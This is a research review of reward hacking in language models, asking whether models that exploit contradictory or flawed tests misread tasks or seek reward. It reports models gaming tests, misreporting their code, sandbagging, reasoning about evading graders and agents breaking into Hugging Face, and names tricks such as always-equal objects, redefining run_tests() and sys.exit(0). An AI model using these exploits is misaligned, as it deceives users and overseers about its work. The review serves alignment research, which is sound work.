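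Training might also strengthen a disposition to pick whichever reading is convenient. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether models can do this by telling them to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some". In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave away only one object. On a separate multiple-choice question, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

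The second experiment used ambiguous tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be grouped in two ways. Each rule appeared twice, with the tax rates swapped. A model with a fixed misunderstanding would group the words the same way both times and pay the low rate only once, whereas a model that chose whichever reading was convenient would switch groupings and pay the low rate both times. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited this kind of ambiguity more than the other models.

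Choi and colleagues gave the models the conflicting goal, so their results show an ability rather than something that reinforcement learning instilled. But the same swap could be useful for code. When the tests require more work than the written description, a model that sincerely believes the tests are the task should still follow them, while a model that prefers convenient readings should follow the description.

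### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a benchmark whose tests contradict the task descriptions. It uses 103 single-function problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks in real software repositories from SWE-bench, with tests altered by Claude Sonnet 4. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, so a test that required f(2) to be 4 might now require 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test alongside the altered one. A model can pass all the tests only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

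The one-off version leaves more room for an honest mistake, since the altered test might reflect an exception that the description left out. No ordinary function returns both 4 and 5 for the same input, so passing the conflicting version usually takes a trick. GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any string it was compared with. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted how often the tests called its code and gave a different answer the second time. (A few conflicts are milder. One pair of tests looks for two different names in an error message, and a message containing both would pass.)

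On the repository tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off cases and 54% of the conflicting ones. Misreading could explain part of the first rate but probably not much of the second. The difference between the two rates doesn't measure misreading, though, because conflicting tests are also harder to pass.

If a model cheats because it misread the task, clearer instructions should make it cheat less. On the conflicting single-function problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt asked them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. The strictest prompt told them that if a test was flawed, they should stop and explain the flaw, and not fit their code to it. With that prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from as high as 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%.

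The strict prompt seems to have cleared up a misunderstanding, although the models may instead have taken it as a clue to what the grader would accept. It was less effective on the repository tasks, where GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under a version of the strict prompt, compared with 66% under a looser one. Letting the models flag the problem for a human and end the run worked much better there. This reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Many of the two OpenAI models' exploits may therefore have occurred because the models could detect that something was wrong but had no accepted way to stop.

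### Noticing a conflict and knowing what the user wants

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, examined what models wrote while exploiting contradictory tests and what they reported afterward. They gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to implement the specification and not to edit the tests, but also made acceptance depend on passing every test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes and reported the bad test in 238 of them. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 episodes.

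Two judge models agreed that the reasoning recognized the conflict between the tests and the specification in 97% of the cheating episodes. But a model can notice this conflict and still sincerely conclude that it should follow the tests, especially when acceptance depends on them. Stronger signs of knowing exploitation were less common. In 34% of the cheating episodes, the model called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. In 35%, it considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice, and in 22%, its report misrepresented the code as following the specification.

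Ozer and Nti then told the models that the specification takes priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. No model cheated in any of the 280 new episodes. Gemini 3.6 Flash had cheated in all 120 of its earlier episodes, had never clearly explained the conflict, and had misrepresented its code in 53% of its reports. Those misleading reports suggest that it knew it was breaking the rules, but the fact that it stopped cheating entirely after the clarification suggests that it had misread the task. A model that does whatever it expects to be accepted could also have behaved in both of these ways.

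Disclosure is also hard to interpret. A model that has misread the task has nothing to disclose, and *AgentAbstain*'s cases suggest that models often fail to mention ambiguity anyway. Nor does disclosure rule out deliberate cheating. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict and asked for the test to be corrected in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes, yet in 57% of those 83 it had called its own approach a hack or cheating. It also cheated in 26 of 60 episodes when a note in the prompt said that a human auditor would review every file change, compared with 57 of 60 without the note. The note didn't specify whether the tests or the specification took priority, so a misreading alone doesn't easily explain the drop.

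A model that seems to be hiding an exploit may be explaining its code sincerely. In one repository task in *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace two outdated database settings with newer ones, but the altered test required the outdated setting to override the newer one when both were present. Claude wrote code that did this and justified it as "backward compatibility", a common reason for keeping old behavior. A monitor model accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

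Reinforcement learning could make explanations based on a misreading of the task more common, whether or not they are sincere, because it favors any sentence that makes a rewarded exploit more likely. A model trained this way might rationalize its exploits in the same words it would use if it had honestly misunderstood the task.

Researchers can also ask the model afterwards whether the user wanted the exploit, as METR did with o3 in June 2025. o3 consistently said that the user did not want one of its exploits, but it defended some others as what the user wanted. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on cybersecurity tasks, reports that METR had found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite and in over 30% of runs on a set of research engineering tasks.

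When o3 disowns an exploit, it may have recognized the violation only after METR drew attention to it. A defense of an exploit could reflect a real misreading of the task or an after-the-fact justification. Stated judgments can also be a poor guide to behavior. In Ozer and Nti's study, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes.

### Optional shortcuts in BaitBench

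A model given a contradictory test cannot meet every requirement. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the exploit optional. Its agents build models that predict values in tables of synthetic data. In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can average an entity's known values to predict the missing one. This greatly improves the public score but is useless on a hidden test with new entities. In the second task, the public test rows have near-copies in the training data. The third task has random labels, so there is nothing to learn.

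Across seven agents, judge models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Many of these exploits would be easy to commit in good faith. The instructions describe the goal simply as getting the lowest error, and copying the value of the most similar training row is a standard technique called nearest-neighbor prediction. The judges' definition doesn't require intent, since it covers ordinary optimization that fits a flawed measure.

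To find out whether the agents knew what they were doing, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash classify what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both original judges labeled as reward hacking. They report awareness of the specific problem in 59.3% of these runs and at least some awareness in 92.4%. The table shows what each figure includes.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Counted in 59.3% | Counted in 92.4% |
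|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 (42.7%) | Yes | Yes |
| Explicitly questioned the method's validity | 113 (16.6%) | Yes | Yes |
| Raised only general concerns about overfitting or generalization | 225 (33.0%) | No | Yes |
| Showed no awareness | 46 (6.8%) | No | No |
| Left no usable text | 6 (0.9%) | No | No |

Neither figure measures how many agents knew their solution was unwanted. An agent that writes "averaging by entity gives a large improvement" has identified the shortcut, but it may sincerely consider it good modeling. General concerns about overfitting are routine in machine learning. Only the 16.6% that questioned the method's validity give fairly direct evidence that they knowingly exploited the task. The true share could be higher because agents may not write down everything they represent.

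In half of all runs, the prompt included a validity rule. Under this rule, gains from leakage, duplication or entity overlap did not count, and the agent was to discard any experiment that seemed to rely on them. The rule reduced the rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell most, from 62.2% to 37.8%.

Prasad and colleagues also compared matched pairs of runs in which the agent exploited the shortcut both with and without the rule. In the 238 pairs with awareness labels for both runs, the rule raised the share of agents that explicitly questioned the method from 9.7% to 26.5%. The share that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%. So the rule often changed how agents described the shortcut without changing what they submitted. Misreading is not a plausible explanation when an agent has been told that entity overlap is invalid, says its method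 is invalid for that reason, and submits it anyway. The agents that still presented the shortcut as a success are harder to judge, since some may not have connected the rule with their own code.

### Keeping confusion out of an experiment

Because these cases are hard to tell apart, some researchers try to design environments where misreading cannot occur. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking during training, lists "Avoid Instruction Confusion" among its design criteria. If a prompt contains a wrong answer or a wrong test, a model that uses it may just be following instructions. The correct answer should therefore always earn reward too, so that a model that exploits the grader has clearly chosen to.

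*Steering RL Training* treats its results as evidence that the exploit it studies is not confused instruction following. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solves programming problems. The prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, and the model can get full marks by defining that function itself. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of its answers. After training, it successfully exploited it in about 79%, while a model trained without the loophole stayed near 0%.

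The low starting rate shows that the untrained model rarely read the prompt as a request to write `run_tests()`, but training could have taught it that reading. In another 14% of its answers, the trained model solved the problem correctly and still defined an evaluation function, as one might expect if it had come to see the function as part of the task. Some of its functions checked only the examples in the problem statement, which could be an honest attempt at a small test suite. Others returned immediately without checking anything, which is harder to explain as a misreading.

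Excluding confusion also makes an experiment less like ordinary work, where requests are incomplete and some tests are wrong. An environment without such flaws can't show how often exploits begin as misreadings, or whether training turns a misreading into a deliberate habit. Roth and colleagues keep their tasks ambiguous for this reason. They argue that many of the hacks they observe are intentional, because models acknowledge the rules in their reasoning before breaking them and a model that has hacked once almost always does so again. Repetition makes accidents unlikely, but a model that sincerely believed it was allowed to read the files would also keep reading them. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always determine intent.

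### When reward is evidence of what the designers want

Even a careful reader of the task might conclude that the developers want the exploit. They chose the grader, and if it keeps accepting code fitted to the tests, that is some evidence that they care more about the tests than the description. A new employee would draw the same conclusion if their manager approved whatever passed the checks and sent back work that followed the written brief.

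A short calculation shows how quickly this can happen within a single task. Suppose a model starts out 30% confident that the user wants the tests to take priority. If that is so, an honest solution that follows the description will certainly be rejected. If the description takes priority, it might still be rejected by mistake, say with probability 0.25 each time. After n independent rejections, the model's confidence that the tests take priority should be

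$$P(\text{tests}\,|\,n) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.25^n}$$

This gives 63% after one rejection and 87% after two. By then, the model's best guess is that the user wants code fitted to the tests.

Some experimental results fit this account. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback on failed tests raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting repository tasks from 33% to 38%. Ozer and Nti found that telling models they had repeatedly failed and been criticized raised cheating from 68% to 86% among the three models in their preregistered sample that cheated at all. Threatening shutdown left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. They interpret the increase as a response to strain, but criticism is also evidence that earlier honest work was unacceptable, while a threat of shutdown gives no information about what the user wants. The comparison was exploratory and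 doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

During training, a model usually never sees its reward, so it can't reason from the reward in this way. The updates can still change how it interprets requests, until it treats "write this function" as meaning "make these tests pass". One could call this a false belief about users, learned from a flawed grader. If the model tracks what graders accept and adjusts its behavior accordingly, it also fits Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the exploit is wanted, so the supposed misreading is correct in that setting.

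To distinguish misreading the task from seeking reward, an experiment has to tell the model both what the user wants and what the grader rewards, and make them conflict. A model that used the grader only as evidence about the user should then follow the user. The late-training version of o3 sometimes followed a hint about reward even after researchers had called doing so misaligned, which is difficult to explain as a misreading. In most training exploits, the model isn't told of any such conflict, so a model trying to help and a model trying to score highly can both treat the grader's preferences as the best available guide.

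## Training experiments that keep the output and change what produced it

Watching a trained model exploit a grader rarely shows whether it is trying to help or trying to get a high score. Some researchers therefore train copies of a model on similar outputs but vary the instructions or reasoning that came before them. If the copies later behave differently, training must have reinforced more than the output.

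Most of these experiments use supervised finetuning, which involves no reward, so differences in reward can't explain the results. But supervised finetuning also lacks the comparison between samples that lets reinforcement learning distinguish useful sentences from ones that have no effect.

### Honest answers that teach a model to hack

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which removing an explanation from the training prompts increased reward hacking, even though the training data contained no hacks. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. Code could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case. In a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), the experimenters told the model to pass the tests even if that meant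 special-casing, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini hacked 28% of the time.

The experimenters then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and had a judge model filter out any remaining hacks. Checking by hand, they found two or three special cases that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest code.

One copy of the model was finetuned on these examples with the system prompt in place and another with the prompt removed, and both were tested on new problems of the same kind. Compared with the original model, the copy trained with the prompt hacked less, as expected after training on honest answers, but the copy trained without it hacked significantly more, even though both had learned from the same answers.

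The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before the code. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that one was wrong. In one trace, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 where the right answer was 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy the tests, then decided to write the correct logic first. Such thoughts are a response to an instruction in the system prompt, so training on them without that prompt teaches the model to have them unprompted. Most traces were less blatant. Of ten drawn at random, the experimenters called two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

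They also considered *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even when the text seems unrelated to it. If that were the main cause, the effect should not carry over to a different base model, so they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Training without the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

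One reader suggested that the filtering might have kept mainly problems that are hard to hack, where the closest the model can get to hacking is talking about it. The experimenters replied that with ten samples per problem, they could usually find an honest answer even to problems that invited hacking. They predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Another reader doubted the judge, but the experimenters had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge, because the model picked between two pieces of code.

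A third reader suggested that models have firmer habits about final answers than about how to reason. Training would then mostly change the reasoning, and the answers would follow from it. This would also explain the GPT-4.1 result, since a model that already thinks about hacking has little more to learn from such reasoning, and the honest code would have the larger effect. Training on the code alone would test this. The experimenters agreed that it would be informative but reported no such run.

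TurnTrout, who suggested the experiment, takes it as evidence that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A commenter replied that this conflates two claims. The experiment supports the first, that training on an answer makes the written reasoning before it more likely. The second, that training also strengthens the hidden computation that actually produced the text, is less certain, because the gradient favors whatever change most easily makes the text more likely. The unused concept in the single-update example gained weight this way.

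The result also depends on training by imitation. In reinforcement learning with a grader that doesn't reward hacks, samples that mention special-casing would earn less than average, because they presumably lead to hacks more often than other samples do. Training would then make such mentions rarer.

But filtering can cause a related problem in reinforcement learning. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B can get full marks by redefining the function that runs its tests. Even when a perfect monitor removed every successful hack from the updates, the model ended up hacking in 0.9% of its answers, compared with about 0% for a model trained without the loophole. Correct solutions that also redefined the test function had stayed in the data, and attempts of that kind became increasingly common. When the same monitor instead gave each hack a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution,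 hacking stayed at about 0%.

A penalty based on a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize hacks from the model's internal activations, worked surprisingly well. None of the three runs learned to hack, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. For comparison, the researchers randomly flipped some of another monitor's labels, which made it 90% accurate. With that monitor, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The probe may have detected activity that comes before a hack, so that the penalty also changed some of the processing that leads to one. The difference may also be luck, since each condition had only three runs.

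### Asking for the exploit during training

In the honest-answer experiment, removing a request for hacks made a model hack more. *Inoculation prompting* adds such a request during training and leaves it out when the model is in use.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned Qwen-2-7B base on coding problems whose solutions all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. For some copies, they added a sentence to each training prompt, such as an instruction to write code that works only on the provided test and fails on everything else. They then removed the sentence and checked the models' code against the visible test and two hidden ones. The copies trained with the sentence hacked less and solved more problems than those trained without it. With two of the four added sentences, the model did better than it had before training.

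Four instructions unrelated to hacking, such as one not to write any C#, worked much less well. So a difference between the training and test prompts can't by itself explain the result.

Tan and colleagues ran a more closely matched control using insecure code. Models finetuned to write code with security flaws often become hostile or dishonest on unrelated questions. An instruction describing a model whose code often has a subtle error largely prevented this, but an almost identical instruction with no mention of the error did not.

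They suggest that inoculation makes the training text less surprising, which puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The small model of a single update shows how this could work. With only the heuristic active, the exploit starts at a probability of 0.119, and one step of imitation raises it to 0.246. If the prompt asks for the exploit and the model's tendency to follow instructions adds 5 to the logit, the probability during training is 0.953, and the same step adds only 0.047 to the heuristic's weight instead of 0.881. When the request is removed, the exploit's probability is 0.124, almost what it was before. Kamin found this effect, called blocking, in animals. Here, the instruction is the cue that already predicts the outcome.

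Wichers and colleagues found some support for this account. With Mixtral, a model trained to follow instructions, the prompts that elicited more hacking before training tended to inoculate better, with a correlation of 0.57. But none of the inoculation prompts made Qwen-2-7B base hack before training, and they still worked. The toy model partly explains this. If an ignored instruction is present in every example, it gains weight alongside the heuristic. When both are trained until the exploit's probability reaches 0.953, each gets half of the added weight, and the probability without the instruction is then only 0.622. But a sentence about C# would have the same effect in the toy model, and it did much worse in the experiment, so the meaning of the instruction must matter in some way the calculation leaves out.

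Tan and colleagues tested whether the model's own associations supply that meaning. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they finetuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to the finetuning prompts largely kept the model from learning to answer in Spanish in general, about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. Adding "You are Alice" did less to keep it from learning to write in capitals.

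Inoculation is less dependable in reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B. In *Steering RL Training*, some inoculated runs hacked little after the prompt was removed, while others learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt stated that passing the tests was the only objective and explained the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most. Even in finetuning, Wichers and colleagues saw preliminary signs that inoculation weakens with longer training. They think the additional training may override the model's original understanding of the instruction.

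*Recontextualization* also changes the prompt, but does so between sampling and training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as sampling answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then training on them under a prompt that permits it. The model thus learns to behave well even when misbehavior is permitted. The honest-answer experiment switched the prompts in the opposite direction.

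| Method | Prompt when the answers are written | Prompt during training | Intended or observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-answer experiment | Encourages hacks | No encouragement | More hacking in GPT-4o-mini |
| Inoculation in finetuning | Varies; the data often come from elsewhere | Requests the behavior | Less of the behavior once the request is gone |
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Permits or requests the behavior | The same | Less generalization from the behavior |
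| Recontextualization | Discourages the behavior | Permits it | Good behavior even with permission to misbehave |

Another reported result of the honest-answer experiment is that training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks. That comparison overstates the effect because, as one reader noticed, the model trained on hacks still had the prompt that asked for them, which in effect inoculated it against hacking.

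### When hacking spreads to other misbehavior

Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior sometimes misbehave much more widely, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Training a model to hard-code tests can have this effect. Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on a set of reward hacks and found that it gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts made those answers much rarer, but the model still hacked when tested without that instruction.

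So the narrow behavior can occur without its wider effects. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the prompt described malice in general and did not mention hacking.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the same problem in production reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to hack during this training also became misaligned in ordinary chat and in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. Further safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic evaluations. Presenting hacking as acceptable in the training prompt reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has since started using this technique to train Claude.

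Inoculation does not reduce the reward that hacks earn, so a model can keep using them. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* says that MacDiarmid and colleagues' inoculated models still hacked after training. *Steering RL Training* says that the MacDiarmid study did not investigate learned hacking. The evidence that inoculation reduces wider misalignment is therefore stronger than the evidence about its effect on hacking.

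An offline version of the experiment gives better evidence about what gets reinforced. MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote the prompts of finished episodes to permit hacking, then finetuned a model on the result. Misalignment still appeared, especially on agentic tasks. In the successful version, the permission was in the prompt while the model was choosing to hack, whereas in the offline version it was added afterward. This suggests that the permission has to influence the model as it writes an exploit, and that adding it to the text later isn't enough, though the change from reinforcement learning to finetuning could also explain some of the difference.

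### Behavior that waits for a cue

A model that behaves well without the inoculation prompt may behave differently with it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with thousands of harmless ones. The biographical questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When asked its name in that format, the trained model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs, but when the researchers put the prompt back, the rate was close to 100%.

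Other prompts also led some models to call themselves Hitler, including an instruction to be funny when roleplaying and even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character. Results varied a great deal between runs. Training with a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

The experiments closest to reinforcement learning gave milder results. Dubiński and colleagues had models give confidently wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them, then finetuned GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or another model's. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Prompts that were merely similar or opposite to the original no longer had any effect after GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers.

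Including written reasoning in the training data also seemed to reduce misalignment, but most of the reduction remained when only empty tags were left in place of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the original prompt was 18.4% when the training answers came from a model that had not reasoned, 3.1% when the data included another model's full reasoning, and 6.3% when that reasoning was removed and its tags were left empty. Dubiński and colleagues think the full reasoning works as a longer inoculation because it explains each wrong answer as something the user asked for.

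*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness when the inoculation is an invented word. Misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the test prompt resembled the training prompts by mentioning a quarantine. Negating the original prompt often still triggered the misaligned behavior.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two behaviors in two sizes of Qwen2.5. The prompts that best revived a suppressed behavior put the model into an internal state close to the one it had been in during training. Similarity between internal states predicted revival better than similarity of wording or meaning did. We would expect this from the toy model, because whatever an update strengthens alongside the instruction carries over to other prompts that activate the same features. The evidence is correlational, so the similarity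 may not be what causes the behavior to return.

### Reasoning style, self-image or permission

These experiments show that finetuning reinforces more than the output. Wichers and colleagues trained models on the same hard-coded solutions with different instructions, and the resulting models behaved differently. There are at least three accounts of what else the training changed.

The idea that training reinforces a style of reasoning best fits the honest-answer experiment, where hacking increased after training on honest code accompanied by reasoning about the tests. But it can't be the whole explanation of inoculation, because the prompts that Wichers and colleagues used asked for code with no other text, so their models had no written reasoning to imitate.

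Training might instead change the model's self-image. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became somewhat misaligned after finetuning on odd but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and that the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt prevented this too. Liking bad music doesn't require permission, so the model seems to have taken the answers as evidence about what kind of assistant it was. But the later results don't fit a single new self-image that is active everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of ordinary and poisonous recipes, in which all the poisonous ones were for fish. As a result, the models gave some misaligned answers to questions about the sea but none to ordinary questions. If self-image is the right description, a model must have several, and the context selects one. A change in self-image also explains little about the hacks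 that continued after the wider misalignment had fallen.

The remaining account is that the model learns what is allowed. If so, inoculation should work, because telling a model that hacks are wanted in training gives it no reason to think they are wanted elsewhere. Inoculation usually does work. But a model guided by permission should not adopt an unexpected character after being told never to do so, so the account fails at least for the triggers that have this effect. It is harder to exclude in the honest-answer experiment. GPT-4o-mini never saw a hack in training, but it read many remarks about making the tests pass and could have sincerely misread them to mean that users care about the tests above all. A good way to test this would be to tell the trained model that the written description takes priority over the tests and check whether it still hacks.

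The honest-answer experiment also doesn't show whether training reinforced a computation that targets reward or a goal of passing tests. Its system prompt mentioned both the tests and the reward, but the experimenters counted only how often the model referred to tests in its reasoning, not how often it referred to being rewarded.

### Channeling exploits into a wish for a high score

If training on exploits strengthens some motivation, developers might try to choose which one. Redwood Research proposes giving the model a *spillway motivation* before reinforcement learning begins. This is a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developer describes. It is named after the channels that carry excess water safely past a dam. Redwood Research published the proposal without experimental results but said it was running experiments.

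The desire would have to be easy to satisfy and limited to the task at hand. Developers could instill it by, for example, finetuning on invented documents that describe it or writing it into the specification of the model's intended character. This motive would then already be active when the model found an exploit during reinforcement learning, and the update would strengthen it rather than an equally rewarded but more dangerous motive, such as a wish for long-term power.

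In deployment, the developer would promise the model the maximum score whatever it did, which is in effect outcome devaluation. A model that cheated only to get a high score would then have no reason to cheat, and its other motives, ideally to help the user, could determine what it does.

Redwood Research sees instilling a motivation to score highly before training as a backup to inoculation. If the inoculation prompt always recommends hacking, training puts little pressure on the model to keep attending to the prompt, so the model may learn to hack regardless of it. A motivation instilled beforehand doesn't depend on the model attending to a particular sentence. The two methods could also interfere with each other, because updates that would have strengthened obedience to the inoculation prompt might strengthen the motivation to score highly instead.

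Another risk is that the wish for a high score might crowd out the motives meant to take over once it is satisfied. The model might also tie its new skills to scoring and stop trying hard when the score is guaranteed. A model with a single goal could also be better at scheming than one with a collection of habits.

The proposal also assumes that the exploits come from wanting a score. Calling `sys.exit(0)` ends a program before its tests can fail, and a model that has learned to do this by reflex whenever a task looks hard would keep doing it whatever it was promised. Redwood Research hopes that such reflexes would be less common, and easier to spot and train away, if the score-seeking motive were prominent from the start. But it also warns that a more prominent motive could lead the model to hack earlier and more often in training, which would give it more opportunities to form these reflexes.

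## Behavioral tests that separate an exploit habit from reward-seeking

Researchers have tried to distinguish reflexive exploits from those a model uses to get a high score by reading what models write and by changing the situation around the exploit.

### What a model writes about its reasons

Suppose a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" before it hard-codes a test. TurnTrout's four readings of that sentence lead to different predictions, which can't be compared using a transcript of one attempt. If the model uses "reward" loosely to mean doing well, it should stop pursuing a score that no longer tracks the quality of its work. If it is imitating the AIs in its training texts, a model trained without such texts should write the sentence less often. A model that pursues reward as a means to another goal should stop when reward no longer serves that goal, whereas a model that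 pursues reward for its own sake should continue.

Models also exploit graders without writing about it. Anthropic found in 2025 that models rarely mentioned the hacks they had learned in their reasoning when they used them. Højmark and colleagues report a smaller gap in two versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. If the judge model labelled the transcripts correctly, at least 7% of them contained such actions without explicit reasoning about the grader, but Højmark and colleagues call the judge noisy.

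A model can also know what a grader accepts without exploiting it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses two judge models to give coding transcripts separate scores for whether the model considers the intended task, predicts what the evaluator will accept, and identifies a workable exploit. In its experiments, hacking appeared only in models that could also predict the evaluator on a more direct measure. Instruction tuning seemed to strengthen that ability, while safety behavior partly kept models from using it to hack.

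Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked this kind of reasoning through training in a study OpenAI published in March 2026. They call it *metagaming*, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, a model given an impossible coding task might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits.

During part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, the share of alignment evaluation samples in which the model wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment environments. The model never wrote this on capability evaluations, but metagaming, the broader category, became more common on both kinds of evaluation. Longer reasoning does not explain the growth, because in one environment metagaming steadily increased while the reasoning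 stayed about the same length.

The incentives in the prompt affected how much the model's reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. In one environment, a high score on a set of questions would block the model's deployment, which gave it a possible reason to answer badly on purpose. Reasoning about the evaluation became much more common in that environment, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment.

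Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments over the same period, so rewarded exploits probably contributed little to the growth of metagaming. A model can reason about what hidden tests will check and then write a legitimate solution that passes them, and the update reinforces both the reasoning and the solution.

The table compares o3 at the end of this stage with the version that OpenAI released after safety training.

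| Environment | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The log results look best, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing about oversight. They also could not tell from the chain of thought why the model took misaligned actions. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the copy of the study posted for discussion, suggests one reason is that the model often seems to convince itself that the developers wanted the misaligned action. Such a transcript fits a misunderstanding of the task about as well as it fits reward-seeking.

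In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that metagaming is a well-defined category. He argues that any capable model will form hypotheses about where its prompt came from, and that even reasoning about how to avoid metagaming could count as metagaming. One of the study's authors replied that the concept is loose but describes something real, such as a model deciding not to cheat because a monitor might be watching, even though the task mentions no monitor.

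Agents' motives can remain in dispute even when investigators have over a thousand transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to want to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. It adds that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to their own tasks, and that some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the group. Ending their own runs is hard to explain if each agent was simply pursuing its own score.

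### Taking away the payoff

A more direct test is to make the exploit worthless and see whether it continues, as experimenters did with rats and their food pellets. With the Roman numeral converter, researchers would measure how often the model writes lookup tables, tell it that the tests no longer affect its score, and then give it similar problems without any feedback. Of the four computations, only the one that targets reward should stop producing lookup tables. However, a model that has misread the task could also stop if it takes the announcement as a correction.

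The result depends on whether the model believes the announcement. Let E₀ and E₁ be the exploit rates before and after it, and b the proportion of problems on which the model believes it. If belief is unrelated to what caused the exploit, the share of exploits that depended on reward is

$$s = \frac{E_0 - E_1}{b\,E_0}$$

Suppose the exploit rate falls from 60% to 45%. If the model always believes the announcement, a quarter of its exploits depended on reward, but if it believes the announcement only half the time, half of them did.

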